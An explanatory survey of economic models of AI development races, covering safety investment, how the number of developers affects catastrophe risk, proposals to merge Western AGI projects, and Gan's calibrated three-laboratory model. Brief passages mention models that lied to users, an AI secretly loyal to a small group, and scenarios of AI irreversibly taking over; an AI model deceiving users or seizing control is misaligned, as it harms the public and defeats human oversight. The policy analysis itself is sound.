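The race to the bottom disappears in the first row, even though the teams are evenly matched and their enmity is unchanged. A smoother contest helps less when one team is ahead. If m is 10 and the lead is 0.2, the leader raises its safety level from 0.4 to about 0.53. But it now wins only 69 percent of the time, and the runner-up chooses a safety level of about 0.41, so the overall chance of disaster falls only from 60 percent to 51 percent.

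Narrowing the gap between winning and losing also makes the race safer, because it has the same effect as lowering e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this to a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits.

The atomic bomb's history fits the idea that decisiveness matters. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the route to a bomb was clearer, the United States greatly increased its funding and pressed ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the war escalated over the same years, so enmity probably rose along with decisiveness, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

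In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also point out that leading AI laboratories have published capability results while still investing significantly in safety. The original model predicts that closely matched teams would invest almost nothing in safety. In the smoother model, public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous setting only when the race is highly decisive. A less decisive race could explain the laboratories' investment, but so could customers or regulators, which both models leave out.

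Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous. If the loser also runs risky tests, part of each team's risk depends on its rival, so its own precautions protect it less and it has less reason to take them.

A race can reward developers for cutting safety even when falling slightly behind doesn't mean losing everything. Another commenter on the 2018 post suggested modelling AI development as hundreds of rounds, each bringing money and power in proportion to investment in capability. A company in this position may cut safety a little in every round because it needs the revenue to keep going.

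### What the model leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and at the same time. They cannot respond when a rival slows down, so the model cannot address coordination over time, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can instead change their speed at every date.

People seem to respond to a rival's previous moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers to play a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it also raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

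Players made unsafe choices about equally often when the maximum was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, however, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. They also tended to make more unsafe choices when they were behind, but this pattern was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about willingness to endanger others.

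The founding model also has no option to stop, so somebody always builds the AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give two states a choice between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing to make the technology fully safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Suppose that the states are equally capable, a safe loss is worth 0 and the contest is as decisive as one with m equal to 10. Their formulas then imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6, and that each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between these values, each state prefers to do what it expects the other to do.

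A higher C is equivalent to lower enmity, since it makes losing less bad relative to a catastrophe. It helps here because the contest is smoother than in the founding model, where the cliff would prevent it from helping two equally capable teams. But the pause in this model is temporary, and one of the two states eventually wins.

The founding model also leaves out customers, so a team with a reputation for carelessness loses no sales, and low safety harms a team only if a disaster happens. The model has no regulator to set a minimum safety level either. In the first example, a rule requiring every team's safety to be at least 0.5 would let the leader choose 0.7 instead of 0.4, because the runner-up would have to break the rule to overtake it.

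Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams might have uncertain information, differ in their levels of enmity, or have time to respond to one another. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), describes the model as useful for policy if its results hold up in more realistic models.

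## How the number of developers changes the risk

Adding teams usually makes the race in *Racing to the Precipice* more dangerous, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. The economist Mattias Polborn has since worked on two models that focus on the number of developers, with opposite results. In the one he built with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, dividing an industry among more firms raises the risk. In the one he built alone, two rivals can be more dangerous than three or ten. In both models, a single developer is safer than two competing ones, which is relevant to the policy debate about merging Western AI development into one project.

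### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

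A small race of this kind, with invented functions and numbers, behaves in the same way. Suppose n equal developers each spend a share s of their resources on speed and the rest on safety. A developer that spent everything on speed would reach AGI at a rate of R per year, so its actual rate is R × s. If it arrives first, the probability of catastrophe is also s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe costs every developer D, and developers discount the future at a rate r. In equilibrium, s satisfies

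r × [1 − 2(1 + D)s] + R × s × [(n − 1)(1 − s) − n(1 + D)s] = 0.

Let D be 1 and r be 5 percent. Five developers with R = 0.1 each spend 27 percent of their resources on speed, so the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent. The chance would be 22 percent if two developers owned the same total, and 14 percent if one owned it all.

### Racing when AGI is a bad bet

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, and that firms race even when their expected payoff is negative.

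In the example with five developers, each has about a 15 percent chance of winning safely when AGI arrives and a 27 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe. Each developer's expected payoff is therefore −0.13, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if it gave up on speed, the other four would carry on. Its expected loss, discounted to the present, would then be 0.19, compared with 0.09 if it stayed in the race. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a firm outside the market suffers the catastrophe too, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

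The critical number of developers in the example is 2 + 1/D, where D is how bad a catastrophe is for a developer relative to how good winning is. If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the critical number is three. If it is ten times as bad, the critical number is 2.1, so a third developer is enough to make AGI a losing prospect for all of them.

This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support industry-wide rules not only out of public spirit but also because the rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. The model shows that such a position can be consistent, but not that any particular executive holds it sincerely.

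*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a bleaker version of this result. In its model, every player bears the loss from a catastrophe no matter who causes it, so the loss cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and a worse catastrophe deters nobody. The loss doesn't cancel out in the example above because each developer can make its own system safer. In that example, doubling D lowers the risk with five developers from 27 to 19 percent.

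### Extra resources can help or hurt

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The added resources make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous if it is above. The example also reproduces this. The table gives the chance of catastrophe when D is 1.

| Developers | R = 0.1 each | R = 1 each | Expected payoff when AGI arrives |
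|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 21% | 12% | Positive |
| **2** | 23% | 21% | Positive |
| **3** | 25% | 25% | Zero |
| **5** | 27% | 28% | Negative |

Developers care about when AGI arrives as well as who builds it. Two developers who expect to gain from AGI want it soon, so they have a reason to hurry besides wanting to beat each other. With ten times the resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so they can shift some effort to safety.

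Five developers who expect to lose from AGI want it to arrive late, so they hold back a little. With ten times the resources, AGI arrives soon whatever any one of them does. Holding back then delays it less, so they do less of it. With three developers, AGI has an average value of zero to them, so its timing doesn't matter to them and extra resources leave the risk unchanged. Gan similarly divides the pressure to race into discounting, the danger that laboratories impose on one another, and the contest itself.

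A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers. Dziuda recommends considering policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and capability.

The sizes of the effects in the table are a reason for some caution about this advice. With two developers, a tenfold increase in resources lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points. With five, it raises the risk by 1 point and cuts the average wait for AGI from about seven years to eight months. If outside researchers or governments could use those years to prepare, losing them might matter much more than the 1-point increase in risk. The example does not account for such preparation, and its percentages depend on functions chosen for simplicity.

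### When two rivals are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a different kind of danger, in which a technology destroys everyone if it passes a hidden threshold. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, which for AI could mean how much a system may do independently. Looser limits make the product stronger but may take it past the threshold. The threshold is the same for all developers, so whether anyone crosses it depends only on the least careful one. If no one does, the developers compete for a prize, and those with stronger products are more likely to win.

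A developer with tighter limits than a rival always loosens them, because the rival is already taking the larger risk and loosening adds no danger. In any equilibrium where developers don't randomise, they all choose the same limits, and the developer that values winning most determines how loose those limits can be.

Let p be the value of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe, for the developer that values winning most. A set of common limits can last only if

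decisiveness × (n − 1) × p ÷ [n × (n + p)] ≤ survival elasticity.

The survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when the limits loosen by 1 percent. If loosening the limits by 1 percent lowers the chance of survival from 60 to 58.8 percent, the elasticity is 2. Developers have less reason to loosen the limits further when the elasticity is high, and more reason to do so when the contest is decisive.

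The table gives the left-hand side when decisiveness is 1. The percentages are the chances of catastrophe if risk rises in proportion to looseness, as in Polborn's numerical example.

| Developers | p = 0.1 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.024 (2.3%) | 0.417 (29%) |
| **3** | 0.022 (2.1%) | 0.513 (34%) |
| **5** | 0.016 (1.5%) | 0.533 (35%) |

Risk is highest with two developers when the prize is small. With a large prize, five developers are more dangerous than three, and three more than two. For p = 10, risk peaks at four developers, where it is barely higher than at five, and declines slowly as more are added.

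Adding developers has two opposing effects on risk. With more rivals, a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins, so developers have less reason to loosen safety measures. But each developer also has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so it has less to lose if everyone dies. Polborn points out that death is just as bad for a developer however many others die with it. If p is small, death is most of what a developer loses in a catastrophe, and extra rivals make the race safer. If p is large, the lost prize is most of the loss, and splitting the chance of winning it among more developers makes each of them more reckless.

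Polborn proves that two developers is the worst number when p is at most 1, but the formula shows that three is worse than two when p exceeds 1. A developer with p = 1 would be willing to trade a safe life without the prize for a 50 percent chance of the prize and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that gamble. A developer with p = 10 would accept a 91 percent chance of catastrophe for a 9 percent chance of winning, so the right-hand column describes a fanatic or someone who doesn't believe the catastrophe is real.

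The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first took a position that amounts to p = 0. When he heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk. Later he was willing to continue if the chance was below about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly below that. Polborn calls that precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. The first test of a dry-fuel hydrogen bomb yielded two and a half times what its designers had calculated.

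A race can still be dangerous at a cautious value of p. With p at 0.1 and two developers, raising decisiveness from 1 to 30 increases the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 42 percent. In this case, decisiveness has a far larger effect than the number of developers.

The results for small p have two qualifications. First, Polborn's ranking concerns the safest equilibrium, which developers might not reach. Everyone choosing the loosest possible limits is always an equilibrium, since a developer that tightened its limits alone would become weaker without saving anyone. Second, the inequality ensures only that no developer gains from a small change in its limits. With five developers, p = 0.1 and decisiveness of 3, it allows a risk of 4.5 percent, but a developer would then gain by loosening its limits by a tenth. The lowest risk at which no developer would gain from a change of any size is about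 4.7 percent, still below the 6.7 percent for two developers.

A more practical problem is that the ranking holds p fixed as developers join. If two developers with p = 0.1 face a new rival with p = 1, and decisiveness is 1, the risk rises from 2.3 to 14 percent because all three now match what the newcomer will tolerate. A larger industry is more likely to contain such a developer, and the harm from one reckless entrant can easily exceed the benefit of another competitor.

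### Why the two models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how often a developer suffers from its own carelessness. In both Polborn's model and the worked example, a small shift towards strength or speed raises a developer's chance of winning in proportion to (n − 1) ÷ n², where n is the number of developers. This factor is 1/4 with two developers, 2/9 with three and 4/25 with five, so a developer gains less from recklessness as rivals join.

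In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer endangers itself whether or not it wins the contest. The expected harm from recklessness hardly changes with the number of rivals, but the reward falls, so when p is small each extra rival makes recklessness less attractive. In a race to be first, a developer's carelessness matters only if it wins, which happens half the time with two developers and a fifth of the time with five. The expected harm then falls faster than the reward as rivals are added. The ratio of reward to harm is 1/2 for two developers, 2/3 for three and 4/5 for five, so each extra rival makes recklessness more attractive.

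Adding a developer also means different things in the two papers. In their result on fragmentation, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total of resources, as when a government breaks up a company. Polborn sets no resource limit, and the only drawback of restrictions is reduced strength, so a new developer has the same abilities as the others.

How the number of developers changes the risk depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the first system past some level gains overwhelming power, the risk depends on the winner's precautions. If several companies release systems of similar strength and any of them could cause the disaster, the risk depends most on the least careful company. The present industry looks closer to the second case. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies competing for the lead at the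 start of 2026, and presents a future scenario in which two rivals trail the leader by only a month. But a one-month lead could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly.

Polborn's assumption of a shared threshold is harder to defend. In his model, five developers who choose the same limits are either all safe or all unsafe. Real systems differ in their training and their faults, so an accident is probably more likely with five developers than with two, even if all are equally careful.

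### Mergers and a cautious public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some environments. Consolidation helps most clearly when the pool is fixed. In the worked example, merging five developers into two lowers the risk from 27 to 22 percent. But in Polborn's model with p = 0.1 and decisiveness of 1, merging three into two raises the risk from 2.1 to 2.3 percent. Neither calculation counts higher prices or the other ordinary harms of a less competitive market, and antitrust law may forbid the merger.

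A company's commitment to safety can help even if the number of competitors stays the same. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly binds itself to a slower and safer path, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A promise that the company could quietly drop wouldn't have this effect.

A government could also enter the race with a project designed to put safety ahead of speed. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, this can help because the public project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private developers to be more careful. According to UChicago Harris, Switzerland is advancing a similar approach.

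The case for public entry is weaker if the least careful developer determines the danger. A public project, however careful it is itself, then lowers the risk only if it changes what the most reckless private company does. A project too slow to have any chance of winning would probably change little in either model. Public entry also carries a political risk, because a government that funds a cautious project may later want it to win.

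### Merging everything into one project

A single developer has no competitors, but the worked example still has a 14 percent risk because the developer remains impatient for the prize. A monopoly in one country may also have rivals abroad. If five American developers merged and one Chinese rival remained, the number of competitors would fall from six to two, and two is Polborn's worst case when p is small.

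Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined centralising AGI development at length in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where "Western" mostly means American. A government could centralise development by merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author explains that centralisation means having only one project that does pre-training, the large first stage of training a model, so strict rules for several projects don't count.

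A single project would have no domestic competitor to race, although teams inside it might still compete. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because regulation could restrain several projects too. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust.

Combining American computing power in a single project might lengthen the US lead over China and leave more time for caution, or China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

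The effect on security is also ambiguous. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on government expertise, but it is a more tempting target. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gives a made-up example in which a thief has a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single project. If there were three projects and the chance of breaking into each fell to 33 percent, the thief would still have a 70 percent chance of getting into at least one. One of the authors replies that a national project might employ 1,000 people where three companies had employed a total of 300, which would give spies more opportunities. The authors also expect that the US government could protect between two and five projects well.

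### One bad project or one good one

The participant who gave the example about theft thinks Forethought missed an important argument for a single project. Each attempt to build AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. One misaligned system could be catastrophic even if others are aligned, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. Society should therefore make as few attempts as possible and inspect every system. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of producing a catastrophic system, having five projects instead of one would raise the total risk from 5 percent to about 23 percent.

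One counterargument is that a single success could also rescue everyone. A responsible laboratory might find an alignment method that others can copy, show convincingly that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or prove that careful development can be profitable. If each project had an independent 40 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would rise from 40 percent with one project to 92 percent with five.

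Both calculations assume that developers succeed or fail independently. If every company uses much the same training method, they may all fail for the same reason, and five attempts may carry about the same risk as one. With a single project, any mistake affects the whole country's effort. Another participant compares a single project to nuclear fusion research, where, by this account, supporters of one very large reactor design won most government funding for decades and better designs went unexplored. Others reply that progress in fusion depended on better magnets and electronics, which weren't yet available. The example is too disputed to settle much, but a single project could still neglect better approaches even if this account of fusion is wrong.

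The argument also depends on whether a discovery at one company helps the rest in time. The defender of the urn argument doubts that companies would give valuable methods to competitors and reports seeing no race to the top on safety. The author thinks a good project can rescue the others at current capability levels and for the next few years, but this could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons.

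In a later exchange, both participants become less confident that customers will reward safety, after several companies released models that lied to users and people used them anyway because they were more capable. The author still thinks two projects are probably better than one, and now adds that two are probably better than six. This is nearly the reverse of Polborn's ranking for small p, but it rests on different concerns, namely that two projects keep some independent scrutiny and race less than six would.

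### Who checks a monopoly

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development in one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With no competitors to take its customers, the project could keep its best systems for itself instead of selling them. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to a small group. The project would probably also work more closely with the government, so the two would be less independent and might do less to restrain each other.

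A government could build checks on power into a single project's charter and let many companies sell services based on the project's models. Forethought considers these protections weaker than competition because a later government could remove them, whereas a company can't just decide to have no rivals. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, also argues that so much power would tempt and corrupt the people in charge.

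Neither of Polborn's models includes these risks; in both, a safe win is simply worth something to the winner. A lower chance of catastrophe may not be worth it if it comes with a higher chance of dictatorship. How people weigh the two depends heavily on how likely they think misalignment is. The Forethought paper puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent, which is lower than many people in the field would put it. But someone with a much higher estimate wouldn't necessarily favour centralisation, since it might intensify the race with China.

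One participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that a single project is much easier to stop, because fewer people need persuading. Several others expect bureaucracy to slow it down. Forethought lists this slowdown as a reason the American lead might not grow, but it is an advantage for anyone who wants more time for safety research.

The political argument has since become more heated. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. The R Street Institute (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees, noting that calls for central control accompany every major technological revolution. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

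### Designs between one and many

Some proposals centralise only the most dangerous step. In one, a single project pre-trains and safety-tests the models, and more than five private companies adapt them and compete to sell them. No Western company then races to train a larger model, and the project can't use its models for lobbying or charge customers monopoly prices. These proposed limits would have to constrain an organisation with the most capable AI in the country. Another option keeps several projects but requires a central body to approve any significantly more capable model.

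A monopoly could also belong to several countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, which makes its ownership unusually important. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation set up to run communications satellites. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project, which would allow it to slow down at critical moments.

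The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The plan is meant to end the race among its members without giving one country control, although it can't end a race with countries that refuse to join.

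Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. If they do, merging the developers would reduce the danger less than the plan assumed, but it would still concentrate power.

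## A calibrated example with three laboratories

Most race models show whether rivalry raises or lowers risk, but not how many months it cuts from a project. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates this reduction by fitting a race model to a published scenario. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace for all three, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

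### The scenario and the parts of the model

The main inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing AI development in the United States. The group defines a takeoff period that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI dominates top experts at virtually all mental tasks. "For the sake of example", it supposes three companies, a full-speed takeoff of 18 months and a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over during it. It also supposes that regulation could cut that risk to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it at an average of about 1 percent a month.

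The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how difficult alignment is. Gan's percentages therefore follow from one group's guesses and do not measure the danger.

In the model, each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The laboratory divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and the full-speed shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Capability research speeds up as models improve, because the models help with it. But quadrupling the computing power behind it only doubles its pace. If x is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research, the takeoff lasts

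12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ x)) months.

This gives a takeoff of 18 months when x is 50 and about 22 months when x is 25. Even when x is 0.06, the takeoff lasts only 69 months, because computing power grows almost 2,900-fold in that time. By the end, 0.06 percent of it is more than all the laboratory had at the start.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A year of this research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at each later level of capability by almost two thirds. Gan chose this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a system of risk caps, so applying it to a pause is a further assumption.

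Using a capable system adds to the hazard every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds to it with every gain in capability. Slowing down lets a laboratory learn more about safety before each advance, but also exposes it for longer to the systems it already has.

### The value of a month

Gan defines the *value of a month*, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of H gives a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe, so a 75 percent chance corresponds to H = 1.39.

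At the full-speed research share, the knowledge from an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108, while the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026. The net reduction, after rounding, is 0.083, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. An extra month helps a laboratory much less if it is already going very slowly, because little hazard is left to remove.

Delay is worthwhile only if safety research produces knowledge. Without that knowledge, an extra month would only add exposure, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule.

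### When to stop slowing down

A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each of the N laboratories has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π. The laboratories discount the future at rate r.

Suppose a common rule sets one research share for everyone, so as to maximise the laboratories' combined expected payoff. Arriving a month sooner gains them r and costs them V. The prize doesn't reward speed, because somebody wins it at any pace. The rule therefore slows everyone down until

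V = r.

Now suppose each laboratory chooses alone, but a lottery decides who gets the prize. A laboratory that hurries still gains r for each month saved. It adds only V ÷ N to the industry's hazard, because its own systems account for one Nth of the total. Every laboratory bears that added danger, but the one in a hurry counts only its own loss. The part that falls on the others is the *hazard externality*. A laboratory stops slowing down when V ÷ N = r, or

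V = N × r.

In the race, speed also helps to win the prize. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures decisiveness. When all the laboratories are level, gaining a month raises one laboratory's chance of winning by κ × (N − 1) ÷ N². As a proportion of its expected payoff, this is worth κ × (N − 1) × π ÷ N, where π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake, Π ÷ (Π + N × B). Adding this to r and multiplying by N gives

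V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Under the common rule, delay stops when the hazard removed by another month falls to 0.25 percent. The threshold is 0.75 percent for laboratories without a contest and 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent for racing laboratories. A racing laboratory therefore refuses a month of delay unless that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

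| | A month must be worth | Research share | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No contest** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose κ to make the laboratories race at a 50 percent research share, so the 18 months and the 75 percent in the first row are inputs, not predictions. The model's results are the other two rows and the strength of contest needed to explain the first. A fairly mild contest is enough to produce that race. At this κ, a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by 2.5, so a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

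The laboratories themselves would benefit from the rule. Their combined expected payoff, even discounted for the longer wait, is more than three times as high as in the race. The calculation leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour going slower still, and the public's gains from earlier AI, which would favour going faster.

### A rule with a foreign rival

A domestic rule probably couldn't last for 69 months. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and methods. If the common rule can delay arrival by no more than 12 months, Gan finds that the best research share is 7.7 percent. The takeoff then lasts 30 months and the risk falls from 75 percent to 47 percent. This is a large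 improvement, but the reduction is only 28 percentage points, compared with 69 under the unlimited rule.

Making the contest half as decisive would have almost as much effect as a rule. The laboratories would choose a research share of about 8 percent, and the risk would be 49 percent.

A constant research share is also a crude way to slow down. AI Futures Project considers a similar rule that would reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It objects that this rule would gain most of its time early in the takeoff. Extra time is more valuable later, when systems are more dangerous and can also help more with safety work. In Gan's full-speed takeoff, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. The group would ideally cap each company's risk, but it concedes that companies would pressure the risk assessors and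 that a malicious government could use the assessors' judgments against a company it disliked.

### How much the contest contributes

Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. The share attributed to the contest and to the hazard externality depends on which is removed first, so this result does not show that the externality causes only the remaining 9 percent.

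If each laboratory counted all the danger it created but still competed for the prize, it would stop slowing down at 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 percent, put 3.1 percent of its computing power into capability research, and leave a 33 percent risk. Removing the contest then would close only 39 percent of the original gap, and the average for removing it across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because a laboratory that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Both the contest and the uncounted hazard are needed to produce a race with 50 percent of computing power in capability research.

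The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent risk at full speed, again choosing κ to keep the research share at 50 percent.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of a month in the race** | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| **Risk under a common rule** | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| **Contest's share of the gap, removed first** | 91% | 69% |
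| **Contest's share, removed second** | 39% | 20% |
| **Average of both orders** | 65% | 44% |

Part of this change comes from the fitting. When a month of delay removes less hazard, a much weaker contest is enough to make laboratories refuse the delay. The stopping condition implies that κ falls to about 0.01, at which a year's lead multiplies the odds of winning by only 1.1. The right-hand column therefore combines a safer technology with a weaker contest. If AI were less dangerous but the market were as competitive as before, the laboratories would race harder than the column shows.

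If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits. At 10 percent, for example, a month is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that laboratories would require even if a lottery awarded the prize. They would therefore exceed the 50 percent research share even without a contest. The median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although Gan points out that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

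### Short takeoffs

The calibration also fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. This is a realistic possibility, since Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for its length range from 9 to 18 months.

A shorter takeoff concentrates the same 75 percent risk in less time, so each month with a capable system is more dangerous. In a nine-month takeoff, the loss from an extra month of exposure is 6.4 percent rather than 2.6 percent, while the knowledge gained is worth about the same as before. A 50 percent research share is then not an equilibrium for any value of κ. A laboratory whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as it could.

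Laboratories would still race in a short takeoff, though not at the speed the scenario assumes. With κ held at 0.075, they put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capability research, finish in seven months and face a 77 percent risk. A common rule would extend this to 63 months and lower the risk to about 10 percent.

A small increase in the 40 percent input, which began as an example, can also break the calibration. If a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, the 50 percent research share again stops being an equilibrium.

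### More laboratories, or one careful one

In Gan's model, each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories, because it accounts for a smaller share of the industry's hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The prize in the table stays at three times the value of a laboratory's business.

| Laboratories | A month must be worth | Research share | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
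|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **3** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **4** | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that four laboratories create no more danger than two if all go at the same speed, which isolates the effect on incentives. If each new laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories, and research shares can fall as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five. Each new laboratory brings its own computing power, unlike in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where the firms divide a fixed pool.

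One laboratory's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule. If a single laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The industry's risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The careful laboratory also arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. Less drastic restraint is no more efficient. If the laboratory cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do the same.

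When one laboratory falls behind, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They are more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a small lead also shifts the odds more in a contest between two than in one among three, which is a reason to speed up. The first effect is stronger if the prize is large enough relative to the laboratories' ordinary business, and the rivals slow down. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary, where rivals ignore a slight slowdown and respond only to a large one.

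A voluntary promise by all three laboratories to keep to the common pace wouldn't last either, because a month of delay at that pace is worth only 0.25 percent, and each laboratory requires 8.25 percent when it chooses for itself.

### Publishing every finding at once

In the model, the only alternative to a common rule that slows the laboratories to the common pace is for each to publish every capability finding immediately. All three would then have the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

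The hazard externality would disappear too. A laboratory that keeps its findings secret can arrive a month sooner while adding only a third of the danger that would be added if the whole industry arrived a month sooner. If it shares everything, the same research brings every laboratory's arrival forward by a third of a month and adds the same danger. Its private trade-off then matches the industry's, and the average research share falls to 0.06 percent. If the contest disappeared but the secrecy remained, the share would be 0.33 percent.

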